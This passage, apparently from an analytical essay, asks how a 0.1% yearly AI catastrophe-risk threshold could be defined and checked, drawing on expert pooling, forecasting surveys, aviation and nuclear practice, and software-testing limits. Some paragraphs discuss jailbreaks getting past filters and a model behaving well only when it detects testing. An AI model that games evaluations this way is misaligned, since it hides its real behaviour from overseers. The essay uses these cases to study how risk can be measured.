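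The analyst multiplies each accuracy score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, because an expert who gives enormous ranges is well calibrated but not much help. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the other experts' scores become their weights in an average. If the careful expert and her colleague gave equally informative ranges and both met the cutoff, her weight would be more than 400 times his. The result represents the judgment of people who have shown, at least on the test questions, that they can judge the limits of their own knowledge.

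The US nuclear industry's procedure for assessing earthquake hazards is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which Budnitz chaired. The committee began work after two large studies produced very different average hazards for the same nuclear sites. In the more elaborate versions of the procedure, a project team gathers data and holds a workshop to identify the most important questions. At another workshop, scientists argue for competing models of where earthquakes occur and how the ground shakes. A group of evaluators considers all these models, including ones they don't favor, and gives each a weight on a branching diagram called a logic tree. They present a draft at a feedback workshop and revise it. Independent reviewers follow the whole process and object if the evaluators ignore a credible view.

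The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) sets the goal of representing the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", so the procedure produces a distribution. Suppose evaluators applied it to the model whose safety filter may have a hidden flaw, and gave the flaw a weight of 15%. They would report a 0.01% yearly chance of disaster with a weight of 85% and a 0.6% chance with a weight of 15%. The mean is 0.0985%, just within the example limit of 0.1%, but the 95th percentile is 0.6%, six times the limit. The threshold would still have to specify whether it applies to the mean or the 95th percentile.

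A full study can take years and is very expensive. That may be reasonable for a reactor site, but many AI models would be obsolete before the evaluators finished.

### How the pooling rule can decide the result

The five experts' estimates are far enough apart that the model can pass or fail depending on the formula.

| Pooling rule | Result | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.11% | breached |
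| Median | 0.05% | met |
| Geometric mean (fifth root of the product) | 0.066% | met |
| Highest estimate | 5% | breached |

The mean makes sense if one of the experts knows the true chance and we have no idea which one, but about 90% of the mean comes from the most worried expert. The median is in effect a majority vote, because it meets the limit whenever at least three of the five experts give estimates at or below 0.1%, however high the other two estimates are.

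The geometric mean suits experts whose estimates differ by factors of ten, because it treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors. But it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people judge badly. If the least worried expert raised her estimate from 0.001% to 0.008%, the geometric mean would rise to exactly the limit, although both estimates are far below it. If she said zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of what the other experts thought.

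Budnitz and colleagues suggested a way to make the mean less sensitive to outliers. If one member of a five-person panel holds a view that is rare among specialists, a weight of 1/100 may represent the field better than 1/5. Giving the 5% estimate a weight of 1/100 and dividing the remaining weight equally among the other estimates lowers the mean from 1.11% to 0.19%, which is still over the limit. This adjustment is reasonable for describing a field, but it requires a guess about what specialists outside the panel think, and the dissenter may have noticed a danger that everyone else missed.

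Pooling can also produce inconsistent probabilities even when each expert's estimates are consistent. Suppose only a biological attack or a cyberattack could cause the disaster, never both in the same year. One expert gives the biological route 0.12% and the cyber route zero, another gives the reverse, and a third gives each route 0.01%. The median for each route is 0.01%, and these add up to 0.02%. But the median of the experts' totals is 0.12%, so the panel's estimate depends on whether it pools the probabilities before or after adding them.

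The mean avoids that problem but has a similar one when analysts multiply probabilities. Suppose one expert thinks an attack has a 10% chance of being attempted and a 0.5% chance of succeeding if attempted, while another puts these at 0.5% and 10%. Both put the probability of disaster at 0.05%. If an analyst averages their answers at each step and then multiplies the averages, the result is 5.25% × 5.25% = 0.28%, almost three times the limit, although both experts think the model meets it. A company should therefore commit to a pooling procedure before it sees the answers, because otherwise it could pick whichever procedure gives the lower result.

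#### Keeping the highest estimate

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes that the assessors in a team independently place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. If their estimates differ significantly, they compare their assumptions and reasoning, which may reveal a route to harm that some of them had overlooked. They don't have to agree fully. To avoid understating the risk, the team then records the highest estimate that is still well justified, rather than an average.

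For the five experts, the result would be 5% unless the discussion changed the most worried expert's mind or the team decided that her reasons weren't good enough. This is attractive because colleagues who want a lower number have to answer her argument rather than outvote her. But the result tends to rise with the size of the panel, so a company could improve its chances of passing by keeping its team small. If one expert in twenty would stay above the limit after discussion, a random panel of five has a 23% probability of including at least one such expert, while a panel of thirty has a 79% probability.

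### How far do experts on AI risk differ?

Much of the best data comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

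The experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. These figures cover all AI models, as well as epidemics in which AI plays no part, so they aren't directly comparable with the example threshold. Still, even with both measures, the median was 0.1 percentage points above the baseline, which is the increase the example threshold allows for a single model.

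In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later put nearly the same question to 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By then AI had matched the virologists at troubleshooting, so the earlier panel's conditional forecasts implied a figure closer to 1.5%. The new panel may have seen less danger in that ability, or people may overestimate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds.

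The Forecasting Research Institute also runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, a series of surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

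LEAP's experts also estimated the probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030. Their median estimate was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Suppose two experts accept both figures and consider only those two scenarios, but one thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and the other thinks it is 90% likely. Their overall probabilities would be about 0.17% and 0.91%. A panel that asked only for overall probabilities would miss that they agree about how dangerous each scenario is.

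A panel's answers are also easy to misreport. Panelists for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* predicted what share of the panel would later describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The original version of *Introducing LEAP* reported these shares as probabilities. But a panelist who is certain that 30% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" doesn't necessarily think rapid progress is 30% likely. Readers found the error, and the institute corrected its report. Dawid found the reverse mistake in commentary on climate change, which reported a probability as a share of scientists.

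### Does discussion bring experts together?

Long discussions about the most extreme risks have barely changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect this happened in the 2022 tournament because participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

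In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others extinct.

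A pooled estimate from such a group depends on who is in it. If every skeptic and every worried participant had given their own side's final median, the mean would have been about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%. Adding a 23rd participant would have made the median of all the answers 0.12% if that person were a skeptic and 20% if they were worried.

Forecasters moved closer together after seeing new evidence and one another's predictions. Parry and colleagues first asked their panel to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI and 12% of those with only the internet to complete all three core tasks. In fact, 5.2% and 6.6% did. Three months after the initial survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and one another's predictions and answered again.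 Their median risk of a large outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of their risk forecasts covered a notably narrower range. Because they saw both the results and the predictions, nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from the trial results and how much from a wish to be near the group.

### Is agreement evidence of accuracy?

Agreement is good evidence when experts make different mistakes, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$ and all are equally reliable, averaging $n$ experts is as good as averaging

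$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty experts are worth about two. Recruiting more people with similar training and sources will then barely improve the estimate, although it may make the estimate look more impressive.

Results from the 2022 tournament support both points. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 questions with known answers, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. But superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level by then. Most of the biologists and forecasters in the epidemic study also underestimated AI progress. They expected AI to match top virologists at troubleshooting only after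 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. More discussion among people who shared that expectation would probably not have corrected it.

Choosing members with different backgrounds should help. Superforecasters came closest to predicting the laboratory trial and virologists did worst, but in the 2022 tournament AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the AI progress that happened. A panel on AI-assisted biological attacks therefore has reason to include all three groups. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that very few people understand both AI development and a field such as biosecurity. Participants in their workshop also considered using language models to simulate experts, which would be cheaper, but the models might share the blind spots of the systems being assessed.

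Cooke would test the experts, but testing has limited value here. Accuracy on the tournament's 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so a test would not have shown whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists. The 15 people who were most accurate on the laboratory trial and related questions gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But the middle half of those 15 people's answers still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, on both sides of 0.1%.

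Jackson and colleagues point out that agreement between different methods can be stronger evidence than agreement between people, provided that the methods don't share assumptions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* contains a simple model in which new AI abilities raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the report arrived at similar medians. Their agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than if they had made their own estimates before seeing the model's result.

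Pressure to agree can also push an estimate in a predictable direction. Participants in the workshop discussed an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but worried about the influence of governments and companies that prefer low estimates. One reply is that a single assessor who works for the developer faces the same pressure with nobody to contradict her. This is a good reason to have a panel, but a weaker reason to make its members agree, because a regulator would learn more from a published dissent.

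A defender of the consensus reading could also say that the panel's number doesn't have to be accurate, since the threshold refers to whatever number the panel's procedure produces. Suppose that in early 2025 a panel had put the probability of the example disaster at 0.08%, partly because its members thought AI was years away from matching top virologists. On this reading, the model met the threshold, and continued to meet it after o3's result proved them wrong, until the panel reconvened. Most people would say instead that the panel had made a mistake. But if the panel can be mistaken about whether a model meets the threshold, the threshold refers to something the panel was trying to estimate, such as the evidential probability or the physical chance of the disaster.

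## What if it refers to a physical chance?

If the 0.1% limit refers to a physical chance, it applies to the world and not to anyone's estimate of it, so experts who all agree on a number can all be wrong. The two main philosophical accounts treat such a chance as either a frequency or a propensity.

In the simplest frequency account, the chance of a disaster is the share of actual cases in which one happens. This gives strange results when there are few cases. If companies run 40 models for a year each, the share that cause the disaster can be 0% or 2.5%, but it can't be 0.1%. A reckless company that got through the year by luck would also count as perfectly safe. Other frequentists therefore imagine repeating the situation endlessly and define the chance as the share of repetitions that end in disaster. Nobody can observe these repetitions, and someone has to decide what stays the same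 in each one. The model presumably stays the same, but the number of attackers or the skill of the police might vary.

A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and it can exist even if the set-up operates only once. Karl Popper developed this account largely to make sense of single events in quantum physics. In the example of the filter with a possible hidden flaw, the yearly chances of 0.01% and 0.6% would be propensities. A year without a disaster would not excuse the reckless company, because its model was dangerous either way. The propensity interpretation is closer to what most people want from a safety limit, but measuring a propensity usually requires frequencies, as Dawid found.

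### Which cases are similar enough?

A reference class is the set of similar cases in which someone counts a frequency, and the choice of class can decide the result. Suppose all the AI models ever released have accumulated 4,000 model-years without causing the disaster, where a model-year is one model in use for one year. If they all had the same yearly chance of disaster, we could say with 95% confidence that this chance is below 0.075%, which is within the limit. But perhaps only 20 of those model-years belong to models that can match top virologists at troubleshooting experiments. If we count only those, the upper bound on the yearly chance is 14%.

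The smaller class is more relevant, since a chatbot from 2022 could hardly have helped anyone make a virus, but the class contains far too little data to test the limit. A class that matched the model in every detail would contain only the model itself, just as only Sam was left in Dawid's example. A statistician could instead use all the models and give more weight to the similar ones, but would then have to judge how similar each one is.

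Engineers have the same problem with new software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a forecast based on earlier products can go wrong because the sample is too small or because the new product isn't similar enough to the old ones. More data helps only with the sample size, and they knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

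A good record also doesn't guarantee that the next model will meet the limit. If a company's development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and we started with no idea how reliable the method was, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. So even if we somehow knew that a company's last ten models had all met the limit, there would be a 1 in 12 probability that the next one breaches it.

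### How aviation arrives at one in a billion

People who want numerical limits for AI often point to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that a catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A failure condition is a particular way an aircraft's systems can go wrong, such as losing all flight controls, and a catastrophic one usually destroys the aircraft.

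The number is about sixty years old. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators worked it out in stages for Concorde and the British rules that followed. They thought that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly 10% of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this total would have been impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

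$$\frac{10^{-6}\times 0.1}{100}=10^{-9}\text{ per flight hour}$$

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% probability of suffering one such failure over 30 years. If an aircraft type had 100 failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, that fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average over the same period.

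*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, describes setting an acceptable failure rate as a normative decision that engineering alone can't settle. Aviation regulators made such a decision when they started from the accident rate of their time and chose what share of it to allow for system failures. AI regulators could make a similar choice, but they have no comparable accident record to start from.

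#### Fault trees and independence

No manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours to check the limit, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the catastrophe and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They add the probabilities of rare failures when any one of them would be enough, and multiply the probabilities of independent failures when all of them must happen together.

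Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if two hydraulic channels fail in the same hour, and service records show that each channel fails once in 50,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000}\times\frac{1}{50{,}000}=4\times 10^{-10}\text{ per hour}$$

This is less than half the limit. But if 1% of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft loses both channels about once in 5 million hours, which is 200 times the limit.

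Much of the work is therefore looking for shared causes, such as fires, bird strikes and maintenance errors. If a manufacturer can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA treats them as one failure, and with few exceptions it doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA also acknowledges that component data are rarely precise enough for accurate estimates. It may still accept a result up to three times the limit, but a result below the limit isn't sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

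The FAA's probability is a predicted frequency. It is the number of times engineers expect the failure during the working lives of all aircraft of that type, divided by the total hours flown. This fits the physical reading well, but the FAA doesn't apply it to everything that can bring down an aircraft. It excludes sabotage and considers it infeasible to put probabilities on the crew's errors. It also exempts some evacuation equipment and requires specific design features instead, because evacuations happen in too many ways for anyone to determine a probability. An AI-assisted attack is deliberate, depends on human decisions and could happen in many ways, so aviation is a weak precedent for a numerical limit on AI misuse.

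AI developers would also have trouble drawing the tree. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical method assumes engineers can list in advance the main ways a system can fail, which nobody can do for general-purpose AI. An AI model also has no parts like pumps, whose failure rates engineers can look up. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales and other companies, explains that the behavior of a machine-learning component comes mostly from data and not from written instructions. The paper covers only systems that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before they enter service, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers of frontier models use heavily.

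The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (an account of a 2025 meeting that shares its title with Koessler and colleagues' paper) records a reply to part of this objection. When some participants argued that AI was too new for such limits, others answered that people began discussing thresholds for nuclear power while it was still new. That is a fair answer about novelty, but reactors contained many pumps and valves of kinds that other industries had used for years.

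### Why testing can't show such rates for software

Software doesn't wear out, and a program either has a certain fault or doesn't. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, argue that its failures are still random because its surroundings supply a varying stream of inputs, some of which trigger the fault. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its users. The same is true of an AI model, although most models also generate their words partly at random and so can give different answers to the same request.

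Very low failure rates take too long to measure by running the program and waiting for it to fail. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini got a similar result. They found that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for $t$ hours without failure should give it an even chance of lasting another $t$ hours. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years, before giving the program an even chance of lasting another billion.

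Engineers hoped to avoid this by copying what works for hardware. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, their combined failure rate would be tiny. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because inputs that are difficult for one team tend to be difficult for the others.

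Even a long test can miss this. Suppose that each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they instead fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

AI safeguards often have layers too. Suppose a model answers 1% of dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 1% of dangerous answers. If the failures are independent, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets through. But a disguise that fools the model may well also fool the filter. If the filter misses half of the dangerous answers that the model gives, one dangerous request in 200 gets through, which is 50 times as many.

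In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers let engineers simulate far more testing than they could in 1993. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

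### How much testing would the example threshold need?

The example threshold is much looser than aviation's limit, but testing it directly is still hopeless. Suppose each trial has the same chance $p$ of a disaster and the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials without a disaster is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.1%, we need enough trials that a chance of 0.1% would produce a perfect record at most 5% of the time:

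$$0.999^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995$$

If a trial is one year's use of one model, we need about 3,000 model-years without a disaster. Fifty models would take 60 years to reach that total, and we would have to assume they were all equally dangerous. A single disaster during that time would raise the requirement to about 4,740 model-years.

"95% confident" describes how good the test is at catching dangerous models. It doesn't mean that a model with a perfect record has a 95% probability of being within the limit. That probability also depends on how common safe models were to begin with, which the test does not measure.

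It may seem better to count requests, since users make so many of them. Suppose a model receives a billion independent requests a year, and each has a 1 in 10 billion chance of leading to the disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in the year is

$$1-(1-10^{-10})^{10^9}\approx 1-e^{-0.1}\approx 9.5\%$$

This is 95 times the limit. For the yearly chance of a disaster to fall to 0.1%, the chance per request must be no more than about 1 in a trillion. Being 95% confident of that would take about 3 trillion requests without a disaster. At a billion requests a year, that would take 3,000 years, so counting requests instead of years saves no time by itself.

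Testers could save time by sending requests faster than users do. Butler and Finelli found that this can work for systems that rarely receive inputs. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test that would take over a million years for a program that receives ten inputs per second takes about 16 months for one that receives one input a day. An AI model with a billion requests a year handles about 32 per second, so testers would need enormous capacity to send requests much faster than its users do. At a tenth of a cent per request, 3 trillion requests would cost $3 billion. Requests made in a test also don't kill anyone, so testers could only count answers that looked dangerous.

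The 9.5% figure also depends on requests being independent, which real ones aren't. Suppose the average chance is still 1 in 10 billion per request, but each disaster comes from an attacker who needs 100 requests to plan it. The model then contributes to a disaster about once in 1,000 years instead of once in ten, and the yearly chance falls from 9.5% to about 0.1%. We therefore can't calculate the yearly risk from a limit per request without also knowing how the dangerous requests are grouped.

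### From test results to a catastrophe rate

Researchers can measure many things about AI as frequencies, such as how often a model answers dangerous requests, how often monitoring catches staged sabotage, and how often novices complete laboratory tasks with a model's help. In standard tests of plainly harmful requests, developers often report failure rates of about 1% or less. Rates under deliberate attack vary more and are usually higher. For example, Anthropic reported in early 2025 that new filters had cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

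These tests are big enough to measure failures that happen a few percent of the time, but not rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 answers, none of them harmful, are enough to show with 95% confidence that harmful answers occur less than 1% of the time. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this. But the largest test suite in Kaur's review has 2,100 prompts, too few to show a rate below 0.1% even for harmful answers, let alone deaths.

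Larger tests would help, but the failure rate also depends on who is sending the requests. Suppose there is a 2% probability per year that a capable group attempts an attack, and a 50% probability that the attempt succeeds if the group gets past the filter. In tests, 1% of dangerous requests get past. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 2% × 1% × 50% = 0.01%, a tenth of the limit. But the 1% comes from a fixed list of requests, and a determined group will change its approach whenever it fails. If such a group has a 60% probability of eventually getting through, the yearly risk is 0.6%, six times the limit, even though the filter and its test score are unchanged.

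Real attackers adapt. After publishing its 4.4% figure, Anthropic invited the public to attack the filtered model, and within about a week four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge.

One remedy is to hire skilled people to attack the model. This can be far more efficient than a longer list of prompts, because a skilled attacker's failure is stronger evidence of safety than a harmless answer to a prompt. Kaur imagines a team whose campaigns would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers on a fixed test meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and a real team would have to establish its own rates on models known to be safe or unsafe. Its failure would also be evidence only about the safeguards, not about how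 many groups will attempt an attack.

A different problem arises if the model behaves well whenever it notices that it is being tested, because 3 trillion clean answers would then show only how it behaves in tests. Kaur points out that extra trials would add little, since they all depend on the same choice by the model. Making the tests more realistic would help more than making them longer.

Test results also go out of date. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one software fault can introduce a worse one, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. AI companies replace their models and filters too often to complete such a run. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a model can do depends partly on its prompts, tools and surrounding software, so even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone connects it to new tools.

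A catastrophe would end the series of similar trials. After the first AI-assisted attack to kill 1,000 people, companies would change their safeguards and governments would change the law, so the following year would not be a similar trial.

### Does a unique catastrophe have a physical chance at all?

An event that can happen only once can still have a definite chance. An atom of radium-226 can decay only once, but physicists know that it has about a 0.04% chance of decaying in the next year. They know this because all such atoms are alike and they have observed enormous numbers of them, whereas no two years of AI use are alike in that way.

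A deeper objection is that the exact state of the world on release day may already determine whether the disaster will happen. Its physical chance would then be either 0% or 100%. Every model that turned out to be harmless would have met the limit all along, but nobody could have known this in advance. A limit of 0.1% would also permit the same models as a limit of 50%.

The usual reply is that chances can exist at a less detailed level of description. The laws of physics may determine the result of each coin toss, but tiny differences in how people toss the coin make heads come up about half the time, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real chance. David Lewis thought it was not, because he held that every chance in a deterministic world is either 0 or 1.

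Even if coin tosses have physical chances, the case that an AI catastrophe has one is weaker. Millions of people use a model for unrelated reasons, so the share of requests that get past a filter can be as stable as the share of tosses that land heads. But only a few groups might be able to kill 1,000 people with a model's help, and whether one of them tries could depend on a single leader's decision or a police raid. When an analyst gives an attempt a 2% probability, she is more plausibly describing her own uncertainty than a stable tendency of the group. Multiplying her 2% by the filter's measured failure rate therefore doesn't give a purely physical chance.

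Comparisons of physical chances are easier to defend than exact values. Cold weather stiffened the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters and made a disaster more likely. That was true whatever NASA's managers believed, and even though nobody could state the exact chance. Similarly, removing a working filter from a model makes an attack more likely to succeed. The physical reading therefore fits Anthropic's phrase "significantly more likely" much better than it fits a limit of 0.1%.

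## Can one threshold use both belief and chance?

An analyst who multiplies her own 2% probability of an attack by a filter's measured failure rate is mixing belief with chance. A more orderly way to combine them is to treat the physical chance of disaster as an unknown quantity and have the analyst state how likely she thinks each possible value is. The threshold then limits some summary of these credences.

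Nuclear risk analysts have used both belief and chance for decades. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) thought that people who argued over whether probability is a frequency or a belief were using one word for two things. They used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. They put beliefs on a common scale by comparing them with draws from a basket of numbered coupons.

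Kaplan and Garrick then compared two questions about a coin. You can say how likely heads is on the next toss with a single number, but you need a curve to say what share of the next 10,000 tosses will land heads. You might think 50% the most plausible share but allow for a bent coin. They called the curve a "probability of frequency". For a power plant, they imagined running the same plant for millions of years and counting how often something went wrong. Nobody can do this, so the analyst gives a probability to each possible frequency. She might be 90% confident that accidents above a certain size happen no more than once in 10,000 years.

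Kaplan and Garrick had a practical reason for this. When analysts present a risk estimate, someone always asks how confident they are in it. That question makes sense if the estimate is of a frequency, but little sense if it is already a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick also held that two rational people with the same evidence must draw the same curve, so their "probability" is closer to evidential probability than to one assessor's credence.

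### The Principal Principle

David Lewis's rule for matching credences to known chances, which he named the Principal Principle in 1980, links the assessor's beliefs to the chance. If $\mathrm{Cr}$ is an assessor's credence and $\mathrm{ch}(A)$ is the physical chance of the disaster $A$, then

$$\mathrm{Cr}(A\mid \mathrm{ch}(A)=x)=x$$

as long as she knows nothing about the outcome except what bears on its chance. If she isn't sure of the chance, her credence in the disaster should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

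$$\mathrm{Cr}(A)=\sum_x \mathrm{Cr}(\mathrm{ch}(A)=x)\,x$$

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the yearly chance of the example disaster is 0.01% and 10% sure that it is 2%. Her credence in the disaster is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.209%. A colleague is certain that the chance is exactly 0.209%. The two should accept the same bets about next year, and a limit on credence alone would treat them alike, but they would respond very differently to a disaster. The first assessor would become about 96% sure that the chance is 2%, and if nothing else changed, she would put the risk for the following year at about 1.9%. Her colleague would still put it at 0.209%.

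### Which number has to be below the limit?

The first assessor's model can meet or breach the example threshold of 0.1% per year, depending on how the threshold summarizes her credences.

| Rule | Her figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mean chance is at most 0.1% | 0.209% | breached |
| The median chance is at most 0.1% | 0.01% | met |
| She is at least 90% confident that the chance is at most 0.1% | 90% | met |
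| She is at least 95% confident that the chance is at most 0.1% | 90% | breached |

The median rule is close to the more-likely-than-not test in most US civil cases.

A rule based on a confidence level does not account for how bad the unlikely case is. If the higher chance were 50% instead of 2%, the mean would rise to about 5%, but the model would still meet the 90% rule. The mean can also be the more lenient test. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the chance is 0.01% and 20% sure that it is 0.12%. The mean is 0.032%, well within the limit, but the model breaches the 90% rule because she is only 80% sure that the chance is within the limit, even though it is at worst slightly too high.

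The mean seems better for limiting the number of disasters. Suppose a regulator reviews 1,000 models like the one in the table, and 100 of them actually have the 2% chance. The regulator would approve them all under the 90% rule and could expect about two disasters a year, twice as many as if every model had a 0.1% chance. It would approve none of them under the mean rule. A confidence level is suited to ensuring that few individual models exceed the limit.

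A threshold that uses both belief and chance has to specify the statistic or the confidence level. "At most 0.1%, with high confidence" is too vague, because "high" could mean 90% or 95%.

The split between the two chances also shows what the company could do to meet the rules. Suppose models with the lower chance always pass a certain test, and models with the higher chance pass it 40% of the time. If the company's model passes, the assessor's credence in the higher chance falls from 10% to about 4.3%. Her mean falls to 0.095%, and the model meets all four rules. Waiting wouldn't help much, since it would take 43 years without a disaster to bring her mean below 0.1%.

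### What US nuclear regulators do

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. One goal is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. That 0.1% is a share of another risk and is unrelated to the limit in the example threshold. Because deaths among neighbors are hard to calculate, the NRC also uses a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for the frequency of core damage. If 100 reactors were exactly at that guideline, there would be about one case of core damage per century among them.

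The NRC chose to base its safety goals on the mean of a probability distribution. Travers (1999), *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper from the agency's executive director for operations, explains that the goals implicitly allow for uncertainty by using the mean. The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for operators who want to change a licensed plant, describes how to calculate it. Analysts give a probability distribution to each uncertain quantity, such as how often a pump fails. Software combines these into a distribution for the frequency of core damage, and the analysts compare its mean with the guideline. The NRC says the distributions for quantities like the pump's failure rate can be interpreted as the analyst's degree of belief, given that the model is correct.

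The engineer George Apostolakis defended this interpretation in a 1990 article in *Science*. He argued that safety assessments of reactors and chemical plants concern events too rare to count, so analysts must combine test results and operating records with experts' opinions. In his view, only a theory that treats probability as a degree of belief lets them put all this evidence on one scale. If the numbers are beliefs, other people need to examine the reasons for them. Apostolakis calls peer review essential to the process in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2003).

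The mean includes only the uncertainties that analysts have put into the calculation. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about a model's inputs, which the mean handles adequately, from uncertainty about whether the model is right and whether it leaves anything out. Analysts sometimes weight rival models, as the SSHAC procedure does for earthquakes, but more often they adopt one model and check whether a reasonable alternative would change the verdict. The NRC considers it difficult or even impossible to estimate the size of risks that nobody has analyzed, such as the effect of how well a plant's organization performs. The agency therefore also requires several independent layers of protection and doesn't base decisions on the calculated risk alone.

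Kaplan and Garrick were more optimistic about omissions. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list of possible accidents and estimating its frequency with Bayes' theorem, using the fact that no such accident has happened yet. This is better than leaving omissions out of the total, but a short record is weak evidence. For AI models with a few years of use, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior, as it did for the two Bayesians with the same three-year record.

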